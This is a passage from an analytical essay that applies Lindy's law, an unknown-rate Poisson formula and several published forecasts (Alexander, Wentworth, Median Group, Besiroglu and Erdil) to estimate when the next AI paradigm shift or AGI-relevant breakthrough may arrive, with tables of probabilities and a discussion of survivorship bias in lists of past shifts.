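These tests are easier to pass than they sound because the 95% range is so wide. It puts the remaining time between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age. For a paradigm gap that has lasted nine years, that means between 12 weeks and 351 years. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies a harder test by measuring how often the single best guess is close. Bathing machines, the wheeled huts in which swimmers changed, lasted for about 185 years from 1735. Someone who guessed each year that they were halfway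 through their life would have been within 25% of the true total only between 1805 and 1851, about a quarter of the time.

Ord explains how the rule can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. If someone guesses in every year of a thing's life that its remaining life equals its present age, half the guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the thing is, but they can still be far off. In the 26-year gap on the strict list, applying the rule in 1990 would have put the next shift in 1994, and applying it in 2008, four years before AlexNet, would have put it in 2030.

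Caves objects more basically that Gott's random-visit argument no longer applies once a person knows the age of the thing, as Gott did with the Wall. He agrees that a visitor who has no idea how old something is should regard every point in its life as equally likely. When the age is known, he would start with prior beliefs about how long such things last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the current age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. In his examples, Gott's formula gives a stranger at her fiftieth birthday party an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. For an excited atom known to decay after 20 minutes on average, the formula gives a one in five chance of surviving another hour after the first 15 minutes, when the true chance is 5%.

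Lindy's law is a reasonable way to forecast for someone who knows only something's age. A baseball example is closer to paradigm shifts because it concerns the wait for an event that has happened before. In 1996 a writer for The New York Times asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott was 95% confident that they would win after more than two years but before 5077. They won in 2005. Lindy's law gave a 10% chance of a win within nine years. Someone who ignored the drought and treated the team as one of about thirty with equal chances would have said 26%. One result can't show which method is better, but the second takes into account how many teams compete, which is relevant and which Lindy's law ignores. In AI, the comparable information is the record of earlier gaps.

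### When the rate is unknown

Two or four past shifts are too few to determine the rate in the constant-rate model. A better calculation would weight many possible rates by how well they fit the record.

Laplace's rule of succession is an old way to estimate probabilities from short records. After *N* trials with *S* successes, it gives the chance of success on the next trial as (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2). The rule works well for draws from an urn, but time doesn't divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her colleague, who treats it as ten one-year trials, gets 52%. They have the same evidence and disagree only because they chose different units.

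Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by returning to the constant-rate model and treating *r* as unknown. Before looking at the record, they weight each possible rate by 1/*r*. This weighting is the same whether time is measured in months or years, and it makes a rate between one and two shifts a century as likely as a rate between ten and twenty.

The record then changes the weight on each rate *r*. A finished gap of *g* years has a likelihood of *r* times e⁻ʳᵍ, because *g* years passed without a shift and then one occurred. The open gap hasn't ended, so it contributes e⁻ʳᵍ without the extra *r*. Multiplying the likelihoods of *n* finished gaps and the open gap, which together span *T* years, gives *r*ⁿ e⁻ʳᵀ. The only data left are the number of shifts and the total time, so the dates in the middle don't matter, just as they don't matter for the mean gap. Multiplying by the starting weight of 1/*r*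 gives *r*ⁿ⁻¹ e⁻ʳᵀ.

The last step is to average the chance of *t* more quiet years, e⁻ʳᵗ, over all the rates using those weights. The integral works out neatly, and the chance of no shift in the next *t* years is

(*T*/(*T* + *t*))ⁿ.

When *n* is 1, this is Lindy's law. When *n* is large, the result is almost the same as e⁻ʳᵗ with *r* equal to *n*/*T*, which is what the ordinary constant-rate model gives.

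The constant-rate model has no memory, but it can still produce Lindy's law when the rate is unknown. Ord explains that every quiet year is evidence against the higher rates, so the forecaster's estimate of the rate falls even though the rate itself hasn't changed. Similarly, someone watching a radioactive sample of an unknown kind becomes more confident that it is a stable kind the longer they see no decay, although the sample isn't becoming more stable.

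This table applies the formula to the three lists as of 2026. *T* is the number of years since the first date on the list, and *n* is the number of shifts after that date.

| List | *T* | *n* | Chance of a shift within 3 years | Chance of a shift within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 2 | 13% | 36% | 17 years |
| Inclusive | 40 | 4 | 25% | 59% | 8 years |
| Recent | 14 | 2 | 32% | 66% | 6 years |

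For the first row, 40/43 is 0.93, and its square is 0.87, so the chance of a shift within three years is 13%. The initial chance per year is *n*/*T*, which is 5% on the strict list, 10% on the inclusive list and 14% on the recent one. Over ten years, the formula gives lower chances than a constant rate of *n*/*T* would (66% against 76% on the recent list), because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is much lower than *n*/*T*.

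The 13% is the chance of an advance on the scale of AlexNet or the transformer, while the 25% also covers smaller ones such as o1. Dating backpropagation to Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis would lower the strict figures to 10% and 28%.

The right power is also in some doubt. Sevilla and Erdil work through the case of Chile, which had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. They start the clock at the earliest one and raise the fraction to the power of two, which gives a 62% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. The general rule they recommend at the end would use three, because it adds one imaginary event to the count. Without that event, the formula fails when there is only one past date, because *n* is then zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen again. Adding the imaginary event gives Lindy's law instead.

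Adding the imaginary shift to the AI lists raises the three-year chances to 20%, 30% and 44%, and the ten-year chances to 49%, 67% and 80%. The lower figures, without the imaginary shift, are probably the better ones to use. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary event makes slow rates artificially unlikely, and that the formula is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the original rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance at the first step. Still, with so few shifts on record, the choice can make a difference large enough to matter to a forecaster, such as 36% versus 49%.

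### Alexander's estimate

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander asks how soon to expect a paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer. Nine years have passed since the transformer appeared in 2017, so Lindy's law gives an even chance of another such paradigm within nine more. For an advance as revolutionary as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within sixteen years.

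He then points out that AGI could come much sooner than the median. The formula gives a 25% chance when *t* is a third of *T*, which is three years for a transformer-sized advance and a little over five for one the size of deep learning. From this he argues that even sceptics should put a 25% chance on the necessary breakthrough arriving within three to five years. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 would lower the five years only slightly.

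The arithmetic is right, but the same distribution also gives a substantial chance of a long wait. There is a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized shift takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that one the size of deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander treats the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait because he thinks the growing number of researchers will shorten it, but Lindy's law by itself gives no such limit.

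His result also depends on which version of the law he uses. With Mandelbrot's version, nine years would be the mean wait, and the median would fall to 3.7 years, with a 25% chance of a shift in the next 17 months. Nothing in the history of AI shows that Gott's version is right, though it is better justified because of its link to the unknown-rate formula.

The forecast from Lindy's law depends only on the date of the latest shift. The last entry on Alexander's own list is chain of thought, in 2024, which gives a median wait of two years, with a 25% chance of another such shift within eight months and a 60% chance within three years. Just before OpenAI released o1, seven years after the transformer, the median wait was seven years. Just after the release, someone who counted o1 as a shift would have had to expect another one almost immediately. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula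 when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, and a two-year record is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast.

Alexander avoids the problem by matching the date to the size of the advance, but he then relies on a single date and doesn't use the information in the earlier gaps.

The unknown-rate formula can use all six of Alexander's dates. If the 1950s entry means 1958, there have been five shifts in the 68 years since. The chance of another entry on the list is then 19% within three years and 50% within ten, so the median wait is ten years. This conflicts with his Lindy estimate, which gives nine years for a transformer-sized advance. Such an advance would itself join the list, so the wait for an entry of any size can't be longer than the wait for a transformer-sized one. The estimates conflict because the six-date calculation includes the 43 years between 1967 and 2010,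 while Lindy's law ignores them. Whether a forecaster should prefer the Lindy estimate depends on whether those decades are still relevant to AI research.

### Wentworth's estimate in 2022

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), made a similar estimate in 2022 but was more pessimistic about how much the past gaps can tell us. He thought deep learning was about one transformer-sized shift away from human-level AGI, because he expected that a system that improved on the models of that time as much as they had improved on pre-transformer models would be at least human-level.

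He had expected the deep learning wave to follow the same cycle as earlier ones. Around 2014 or 2015 he told a professor that the enthusiasm would die down, an AI winter (a period when funding and interest collapse) would follow, and a new paradigm would start the cycle again, which he thought took 10 to 15 years. But the transformer arrived in 2017, about five years after the wave began in 2012 and before any winter. Extrapolating from those two dates suggested that the next shift would come in about 2022.

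Wentworth put 20–30% on timelines of about five years, which would mean AGI by around 2027. This included a 5–10% chance that someone would get there without a paradigm shift, by connecting many GPT-style systems that improve by talking to each other. His median was longer for several reasons. He expected the next shift to be much harder than the transformer, but withheld the details because describing the obstacles might help people overcome them. The five-year gap was a single data point and unusually short, so he expected the next one to be closer to the old average. He was also wary of hype in general, and thought unknown problems were more likely to delay AGI than to speed it up.

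In 2022, Lindy's law gave a 50% chance of a transformer-sized shift within five years. The unknown-rate formula gave 23% on the strict list, because it included the 26 years before 2012. Wentworth's figure is close to 23%, but it covers AGI, which also needs time after the shift. He noted that transformers had taken two or three years to start looking impressive.

No transformer-sized shift came in 2022. Diffusion models had already arrived, but Wentworth didn't think they opened up whole new classes of applications as transformers had. He wrote that the next shift was already slightly late, and that if another year or two passed without one, he would move quite a bit toward expecting a much longer wait. The next candidate was o1, in September 2024. If it counts, the gap was seven years, two years longer than the extrapolation predicted. On the strict list, the next shift still hasn't come,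 four years after the predicted date.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave two timelines to AGI, depending on whether models like o1 and its successor o3 would reach the point of improving themselves without help, in more than narrow ways. If they would, he expected AGI in two or three years. His median guess was that they would not and that the excitement about them was very overblown, although he wasn't very confident. In that case, he placed the reasoning models well below the transformer and thought the field was probably still one transformer-sized shift from AGI, with about ten years to go, or until around 2034.

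He also said that if the excitement was overblown, another AI winter was likely in the next year or so. None had come by October 2026, which is some evidence for the shorter branch, though an investment boom can continue after the reasons for it have weakened. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research strategy, he planned to keep working on the foundations of the subject until very late, even if timelines were short. In that case he expected to need to hand some of the work to AI systems, but he thought human understanding would mostly remain the bottleneck.

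### Overdue, steady or settled in

When Wentworth wrote that the next shift was slightly late, he was reasoning as people do about trains, which they expect sooner the longer they have waited. He switched to reasoning in the style of Lindy's law when he added that another year or two of quiet would make him expect a much longer wait. *The Lindy Effect* (Cook, 2012) explains the difference in terms of the hazard, the chance that something ends in the next moment given that it has lasted until now. The hazard rises with age for people, stays constant for atoms, and seems to fall for technologies.

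The next table shows how much this matters when nine years have passed since the last shift. In the first two rows, the forecaster knows for certain that the average gap is 15.5 years, as on the strict list. In the row for "overdue", the hazard grows in proportion to the time since the last shift.

| Assumption | Chance of a shift in the next year | The same chance after five more quiet years |
|---|---|---|
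| Overdue | 6% | 9% |
| Equally likely every year | 6% | 6% |
| The longer it lasts, the longer it will last | 10% | 7% |

Today the assumptions give similar chances of a shift in the coming year, and Lindy's law gives the highest. With each year that passes without a shift, someone who thinks one is overdue should become more confident that it will come soon, while someone who uses Lindy's law should become less confident.

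To call a shift overdue, a forecaster needs evidence that gaps are fairly regular. The two gaps on the recent list, 5 and 7 years, are similar, but this could easily be luck. If shifts came at random at a constant rate, two gaps would be at least that close in proportion about one time in six. Wentworth had only one gap to extrapolate from. The four gaps on the inclusive list, 3, 23, 5 and 7 years, have a standard deviation about as large as their mean, which is what a constant rate produces. Four gaps can't prove that the rate is constant, but they provide no evidence of a schedule.

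The case for "overdue" would be stronger if there were a reason for the hazard to rise, such as old methods reaching their limits. Even then, the forecaster would need to know how fast it rises. Suppose the hazard rises as a power of time, but its scale is unknown and every value up to some maximum is equally likely. Ord proves that, in the long run, the estimated wait still grows as the quiet continues, because each quiet year is evidence that the hazard was low to begin with, and this outweighs the rise. If the hazard rises in direct proportion to time, the formula approaches (*T*/(*T* + *t*))², the same as Mandelbrot's version of Lindy's law. After nine quiet years, the median remaining wait is then 3.7 years, which is shorter than Alexander's nine but still grows with each quiet year.

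Given that result, Wentworth could consistently believe both that a shift was due and that its failure to arrive would show he had the wrong timescale. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for adult humans, so a ninety-year-old is not expected to live to 180.

Ord also shows that Lindy's law fades over time if the forecaster is sure that the rate can't fall below some minimum. For example, someone might be certain that a field with AI's current number of researchers and funding will produce a major new method at least once every twenty years on average. They can use Lindy's law for the first few years of a quiet spell, but should stop lengthening the forecast once the estimated rate approaches that minimum. Alexander's claim that the Lindy figures are an upper limit needs some belief of this kind, which a forecaster can't get from a list of dates.

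## When more than one breakthrough is missing

Alexander's 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years applies to early AGI only if one such advance is enough. Hassabis named continual learning, long-term planning and better memory as missing abilities. If each needs its own breakthrough, and the breakthroughs come one after another, the forecaster has to add three waiting times together.

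### Adding the waits

Suppose shifts arrive at a constant rate of one every ten years on average, which is about the rate on the inclusive list. Two shifts then take twenty years on average and three take thirty, but the chance of getting them all quickly falls much faster than the average wait grows. If *r* is the average number of shifts per year, the chance of exactly *j* shifts in *t* years is (*rt*)ʲe⁻ʳᵗ/*j*!, where *j*! is 1 × 2 × … × *j* and 0! is 1. Over ten years, *rt* is 1, so the chance of no shift and the chance of exactly one are both 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. The chance of three or more is 8%. Over three years, the chance of at least one shift is 26%, but the chance of at least two is only 4%.

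The unknown-rate formula extends in the same way. The chance of no shift is still (*T*/(*T* + *t*))ⁿ, and multiplying it by *n* × *t*/(*T* + *t*) gives the chance of exactly one. On the inclusive list, the chance of no shift in ten years is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance of exactly one is 41% × 4 × 0.2, or 33%, so the chance of at least two is again 26%. The next table gives the results for all three lists.

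| List | Chance of 1, 2 or 3 shifts within 10 years | Median wait for 1, 2 or 3 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36%, 10%, 3% | 17, 40, 64 years |
| Inclusive | 59%, 26%, 10% | 8, 18, 29 years |
| Recent | 66%, 38%, 20% | 6, 14, 22 years |

The median wait for two breakthroughs is more than twice the median wait for one. Many single waits are short and a few are very long, so the median is well below the average. The sum of several waits is less lopsided, and its median is proportionally closer to its average.

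The same calculation works for the forecast in the Astral Codex Ten post, because Lindy's law is the unknown-rate formula with one past shift. With only one past shift, the chance of getting *k* shifts within a given period is the chance of getting one, raised to the power *k*. Alexander's 25% chance within three years becomes 6% if AGI needs two transformer-sized advances, and less than 2% if it needs three. The median wait for two is 22 years, longer than the 18 years given by doubling his nine-year median for one.

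Adding the waits is right only if the breakthroughs have to come one at a time. Companies can work on memory and planning at once, in which case the total wait is the longer of the two. If each has an average wait of ten years, the chance of having both within ten years is 40%, and the median total wait is 12 years, compared with 17 if one has to follow the other. A single advance might also supply several of the missing abilities, since Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to improve many abilities together.

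On the other hand, some new methods won't help with what is missing. Diffusion was a large advance, but it did little to improve reasoning. If only half of all shifts are useful, the rate in the first example halves, and the chance of two useful ones within ten years falls from 26% to 9%. A list of dates doesn't show how much work can go on in parallel or how many shifts will be useful, so the forecaster has to guess both.

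### The Median Group's insight model

Luck has less effect on the total wait when AGI needs many small advances. If advances arrive at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the wait for one advance is as large as the average wait, but the standard deviation of the total wait for 25 successive advances is a fifth of the average total. The forecaster's main problem is then to estimate how many advances are missing.

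The Median Group, a small organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, built a forecast around that problem in 2018 and later revised it. According to *More Insight Timelines*, its researchers compiled a dated list of the insights behind modern AI, going back to Han dynasty China. They defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources, so building a bigger computer doesn't count.

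According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the Median Group took the discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to those made since 1945, having found that insights arrived at a roughly constant rate over that period. The researchers then needed a distribution for the share of the necessary insights that people have already found. Users of the interactive model can enter their own beliefs about this share or use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and also underlies Lindy's law.

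With a Pareto distribution with exponent *a*, the chance that the share found so far is smaller than some fraction *y* is *y*ᵃ. When *a* is 1, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. When *a* is less than 1, small shares are more likely, which amounts to assuming the field has probably only just begun.

A short argument turns this into a forecast. If insights accumulate steadily and the field has been collecting them for *T* years, then *t* more years will multiply the stock by (*T* + *t*)/*T*. AGI will still be missing at that point if the share found at the start was less than *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

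(*T*/(*T* + *t*))ᵃ.

This is the unknown-rate formula with *a* in place of the number of past shifts. The forecast doesn't depend on the number of insights on the list, so forty insights since 1945 would give the same forecast as four hundred. It uses only the straight line and its starting date from history, and *a* is a judgment about how much remains to be discovered.

Epoch AI reads the model as giving a 4% chance of AGI, or of AI with a comparable effect on the world, by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. In its reading, the chance reaches 10% in 2060 and the median is after the year 3000. If *T* is the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, an *a* of about 0.23 gives 3.4%, 8.0% and 15.9% for the same three dates, a 10% chance by 2060 and a median around 3430. That value of *a* is reconstructed from Epoch's figures, and the Median Group may have used different settings. The reconstruction also assumes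 that no insights had been found by 1945. Counting earlier insights would lengthen *T* and, for the same *a*, make the forecast dates later.

If *a* is 0.23, there is an even chance that people have found less than 5% of the insights AGI needs. That is an extreme belief, and someone who had looked at the same list of discoveries could easily reject it. With the same history, setting *a* to 1 gives a 14% chance by 2030, 30% by 2050 and a median of 2091, which is more than 1,300 years earlier than the median when *a* is 0.23.

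Fallenstein and Mennen also used a Pareto distribution in 2013, to estimate the time until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) reports that their median was about 60 years, depending on the exact distribution, and that they took the field to be about 60 years old. The formula gives a median equal to the field's age when *a* is 1.

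Epoch asked eight of its staff how likely the assumptions and method of each of five forecasting models were to be essentially accurate, then scaled the answers so that each person's weights added up to one. The insight model got an average weight of 0.03. Two people gave it zero, and the highest weight was 0.15. Half the total weight went to a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs by comparison with brains and evolution, and projects when developers will be able to afford it.

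Epoch's main doubt about the insight model is its assumption that discoveries arrive at a steady rate. If researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, later ones will come more slowly and the forecast is too early. If growing investment in research speeds up discovery, the forecast is too late.

Both doubts are reasonable, but the choice of *a* is a bigger weakness. Even if insights arrived twice as fast from 2018 onwards, the reconstructed median would only move from about 3430 to about 2725. The model is useful to a forecaster mainly because it makes the question of what share of the work is done explicit. Epoch's review also suggests that models based on past frequencies tend to put so much weight on very late dates because, in those futures, AGI probably needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

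### One major ability every three years

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil tried to list and count what is missing. They had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 Patel, an investor in Mechanize, asked them when an AI system could do everything a remote worker can. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said he would shorten that by about five years, or 20%.

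Besiroglu started from the major abilities AI had gained in the previous ten years. Systems learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then to use sophisticated language, and then to reason abstractly, with coding and perhaps mathematics. He put the rate at about one ability every three years. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so he could also put the rate at one ability for every three orders of magnitude.

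These abilities are different from paradigm shifts. Developers got fluent language, for example, by scaling up a method, the transformer. But Besiroglu's count measures what a forecaster of AGI ultimately cares about, and it doesn't require deciding which papers were revolutionary.

He gave three examples of what might still be missing: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting with agency and autonomy, and understanding images, sound and other inputs as fully as a person does. By the calendar version of his estimate, three more abilities should take about nine years. But he thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before the cost of chips, energy and data centers took up a sizeable fraction of world output. At three orders of magnitude per ability, that is enough for about one more.

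The two versions give different forecasts under the unknown-rate formula. If the record is three abilities in ten years, the chance of at least three more in the next ten years is 50%. If the record is three abilities in 9.5 orders of magnitude, and the next decade adds only 3.5 orders of magnitude, the chance is 12%.

We can't tell from the past whether new abilities arrive at a steady rate per year or per order of magnitude of computing power, because computing power grew steadily throughout the period. The starting point is also uncertain. Besiroglu also gave the nine or ten orders of magnitude as the growth since AlexNet, which came thirteen years before the interview, and three abilities in thirteen years is closer to one every four years.

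Erdil (2025) argues for the computing version in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, writing that most important software innovations seem to need large experiments to discover and seem useless at small scale. If so, extra researchers with the same chips would soon run out of things to find. The Median Group starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that insights are separate from computing power.

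Patel objected that agency might take little extra computing power, as other recent abilities did. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and training it to reason also took a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy to add only because its prerequisites now exist. Someone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and ways to make the model run fast enough to train.

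Patel answered that the pretrained model now exists, so later abilities can build on it. Erdil was not convinced, because AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess without human examples, had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, but the same approach didn't work well in mathematics and other fields. They disagree mostly about whether the missing abilities can be added to LLMs or need another foundation, and Patel's argument is stronger for abilities that can be added. If agency is one of them, the three orders of magnitude of compute that came before reasoning don't need to be repeated.

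The count of three may also be too low. Erdil argued that people underestimate how many abilities a job takes. A travel agent books flights and hotels but spends most of the working day on other things, so a system that books flights would not replace the agent. He and Besiroglu also appealed to Moravec's paradox, that machines do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy. They explained it by evolution, since people have played chess for a very short time, while animals have been moving around and pursuing goals for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, AI first gained the abilities that were easy for machines, so forecasts based on past speed are too optimistic about the rest.

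Erdil argues for his 2045 date mainly from revenue, though also from the count of abilities. He gives a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance within ten. He estimates that the world's wages for work that can be done remotely total about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue, which he uses as a measure of the whole industry, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average pace. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and would be surprised if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. A year later, Nvidia's revenue was still doubling. Fortune (2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported a rise of 106% on the year before. One year out of eight is only weak evidence for a date earlier than 2045.

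### The missing abilities in late 2026

Besiroglu told Patel that, to change his mind, a system would have to combine long context, several kinds of input and reasoning, and act over a long period on tasks that take people a long time, "not just in specific software environments". His example was playing a Steam game to the end, without tutorials, when the game came out after the system's training ended.

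AI systems have come furthest on long tasks. Patel had cited METR, a group that measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. He said this length was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time of the interview. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is about four doublings in little more than a year, compared with two on the seven-month trend. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond that length.

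Erdil objected to these tests in 2025 because their tasks are compact and have clear measures of success, unlike most real work. His objection still applies to the new figures. They are good evidence that models can stay coherent through about two days of well-defined technical work, which is more than many people expected by now, but much weaker evidence about how models would handle a month of vague instructions in an office.

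Agency is harder to settle, because the same tests measure it, with the same limit. Within software, models now plan, act, check their results and correct mistakes for hours without help, so calling the ability absent would be odd. Some forecasters have brought their dates forward accordingly. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that can take over the coding work of an AI company, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Kokotajlo already expected fast progress, though, and his forecast concerns the kind of environment that Besiroglu said would not be enough.

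The closest evidence on games is GPT-6 Astra's score of 63% on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules by acting. This tests the central part of Besiroglu's Steam example, learning unfamiliar rules. But ARC-AGI-3's environments are small, purpose-made puzzles, whereas many commercial games also require fast reactions to moving images and many hours of continuous play.

Within software, AI systems can now stay coherent over long tasks and act as agents, and they have a simplified form of the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. If we cross only one ability off Besiroglu's list of three and leave the record unchanged, the chance of having the rest within ten years rises from 50% to 69% on the calendar version and from 12% to 29% on the computing version. Crossing off two within eighteen months would also suggest that both versions are too slow, since each implies about half an ability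 in that time if computing power kept growing at its earlier pace. Erdil could reply that an ability confined to software shouldn't be crossed off, in which case his estimate hardly changes.

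## Survivorship and hindsight in lists of past shifts

Forecasters list past shifts, whether in methods or abilities, when they already know which methods won, so they leave out methods that once led the field and then faded. They may also overrate recent events, overlook a shift whose importance nobody has noticed yet, or make their forecast at an unrepresentative moment. Some of these errors make the next shift look too close, and others make it look too far away.

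### Methods that led the field and then faded

Alexander's list in the Astral Codex Ten post traces the development of today's LLMs, so it omits methods that LLMs don't use. At least three of the omitted methods would have been near the top of a list written in their day.

Expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts their peak in the 1980s. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the leading researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned businesses at a 1984 meeting that enthusiasm for AI was out of control, and a billion-dollar industry began to collapse three years later. In an article from the same decade, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, called expert systems brittle but also "here to stay", and he had already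 identified neural networks as the next fashion.

Expert systems were expensive because people had to write the rules by hand. MIT Technology Review tracked key terms in research papers and found that the field abandoned expert systems for machine learning, in which programs extract rules from data. Researchers also tried Bayesian networks, support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms before neural networks took over.

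A Bayesian network is the best-known kind of graphical model. It represents facts as points joined by arrows, with probabilities attached, so a program can reason, for example, from symptoms back to likely diseases. Judea Pearl developed the method in the mid-1980s and published the standard book on it in 1988. He won the Turing Award for this work in March 2012, a few months before AlexNet.

A support vector machine separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Its standard form dates from 1995. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests both used support vector machines on hand-designed features, so this was the method AlexNet beat.

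Adding these three methods to the inclusive list, at 1980, 1988 and 1995, gives seven shifts in the 46 years since 1980. The median gap stays at 6 years, but the gap before AlexNet falls from 23 years to 17. The chance of another shift within three years rises from 25% to 36%, and the chance within ten years from 59% to 75%. So a list of only the surviving methods makes the field's leading method look more stable than it was.

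However, the next new method could also fade, as expert systems did. If we keep the 1980 starting date but count only the five later shifts that led to LLMs, the three-year chance falls back to 27%, close to the original 25%. Leaving out the faded methods therefore makes little difference for someone who wants to know how often a lasting one appears.

"Lasting" here means "still in use in 2026", but a method can be in use without being a step toward AGI. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, then the transformer and o1 are dead ends like expert systems, and the only steps toward AGI since 1986 are convolutional networks and the deep learning revival. The chance of another such step within three years is then 13%. Because of survivorship, a sceptic who uses a list that ends in LLMs will therefore forecast the next step too early.

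### Recent shifts and unnoticed ones

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Brooks (2025) quotes press reports from that week that IBM planned to build a physician's assistant and that a partner expected to add speech recognition to it within 18 months. Strangers began asking Brooks about the future of medicine. A list of breakthroughs written that spring would probably have included Watson, but none of the lists discussed here includes it.

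Some of today's recent entries may also drop off later lists. Three of Alexander's six date from 2017 or later. If the five shifts after his first entry had fallen at random over 68 years, three or more would have landed in the last nine about one time in fifty. That slightly overstates how unusual the cluster is, because the nine-year window starts at one of his dates. Still, either shifts have sped up or people judge recent ones more generously. If people are judging recent shifts more generously, the gaps at the end of the list are too short and the forecast is too early.

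Experts also miss important shifts while they are happening. In his January 2022 review of his own predictions, Brooks described transformers as a front end to deep learning. He thought the language models built on them were "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". The transformer was then more than four years old. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post recalls dropping out of an AI PhD in 2016, four years after AlexNet, because deep learning looked like a fad.

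Researchers may have already demonstrated the next shift without anyone noticing. If so, the current gap has ended, and a forecaster who thinks it is still running will overestimate the wait.

The recent list (2012, 2017 and 2024) is the most sensitive to these errors because it has only three entries. The table shows the results of the unknown-rate formula for three versions of this list, each with 14 years of history.

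| Version of the recent list | Shifts since 2012 | Chance of a shift within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 2 | 32% | 66% | 6 years |
| 2024 struck off | 1 | 18% | 42% | 14 years |
| An unrecognised shift has already occurred | 3 | 44% | 80% | 4 years |

One disputed event more than doubles the median wait. The average of 18% and 44% is 31%, so a forecaster who thinks the two errors are equally likely can keep the original figure, but with much less confidence in it.

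The 44% is the chance of another shift in addition to the unrecognised one. If the unrecognised shift is the one AGI needs, the breakthrough has already happened and only the engineering remains.

The dates in the earlier table of shifts allow a rough estimate of the chance that an unrecognised shift already exists. Leading groups adopted the three shifts on the recent list one or two years after the first striking demonstration. With a shift about every seven years, the chance at any given moment is roughly one in six. Including this possibility raises the chance that the next shift will have happened by 2029, recognised or not, from 32% to about 43%. The estimate would be higher if recognition could take as long as it did for convolutional networks, which took 24 years to be generally adopted.

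### Asking during a boom

While the AI field is quiet, people rarely wonder when the next breakthrough will come. Brooks (2024) says he wrote his 2018 predictions in reaction to carmakers' promises of self-driving cars, which he considers as overblown as the later claims about ChatGPT and AGI. Alexander wrote his post about paradigms while LLMs were in the news every day.

This matters most for Lindy's law, because it assumes that observers arrive at random. Suppose forecasters only ask during the first quarter of each gap, while the last shift is still exciting. The remaining wait is then always at least three times as long as the time elapsed. Lindy's law gives that outcome a 25% chance, but for these forecasters it happens every time, so their forecasts put the next shift much too early.

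The unknown-rate formula is more reliable. If shifts arrive at a constant rate and everyone makes their forecast the day after a shift, the formula's probabilities are exactly right in the long run, whatever the rate is. This is because the formula compares the next gap with the sum of the earlier gaps, and all the gaps come from the same distribution.

Booms can still mislead a forecaster who uses the formula, by influencing the choice of start date. The recent list starts in 2012, when the present boom began, and so leaves out the second-longest gap in the whole record. Starting at the previous demonstration, LeCun's 1989 network, lowers the three-year chance from 32% to 21%. The small size of the field before 2012 is a reasonable argument for starting then, but a run of quick successes also makes the date attractive, and would do so even if the successes were luck.

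### Brooks's prediction of 2018

A forecast written down in advance can't benefit from hindsight, though hindsight can affect how it is later scored. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a table of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Among them, he predicted the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it, that papers about it already existed, and that earlier candidates would not succeed.

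Brooks was sure because there had always been a next big thing, though he had no particular method in mind. In the 2022 review, he wrote that neural networks had been the next big thing three times, and he named seven other contenders, including Bayesian inference, heuristic search and frames (a way of storing knowledge about typical situations). That makes ten in the 66 years after the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, or one every six or seven years. His list includes methods that have faded, and its entries are much closer together than those in Alexander's.

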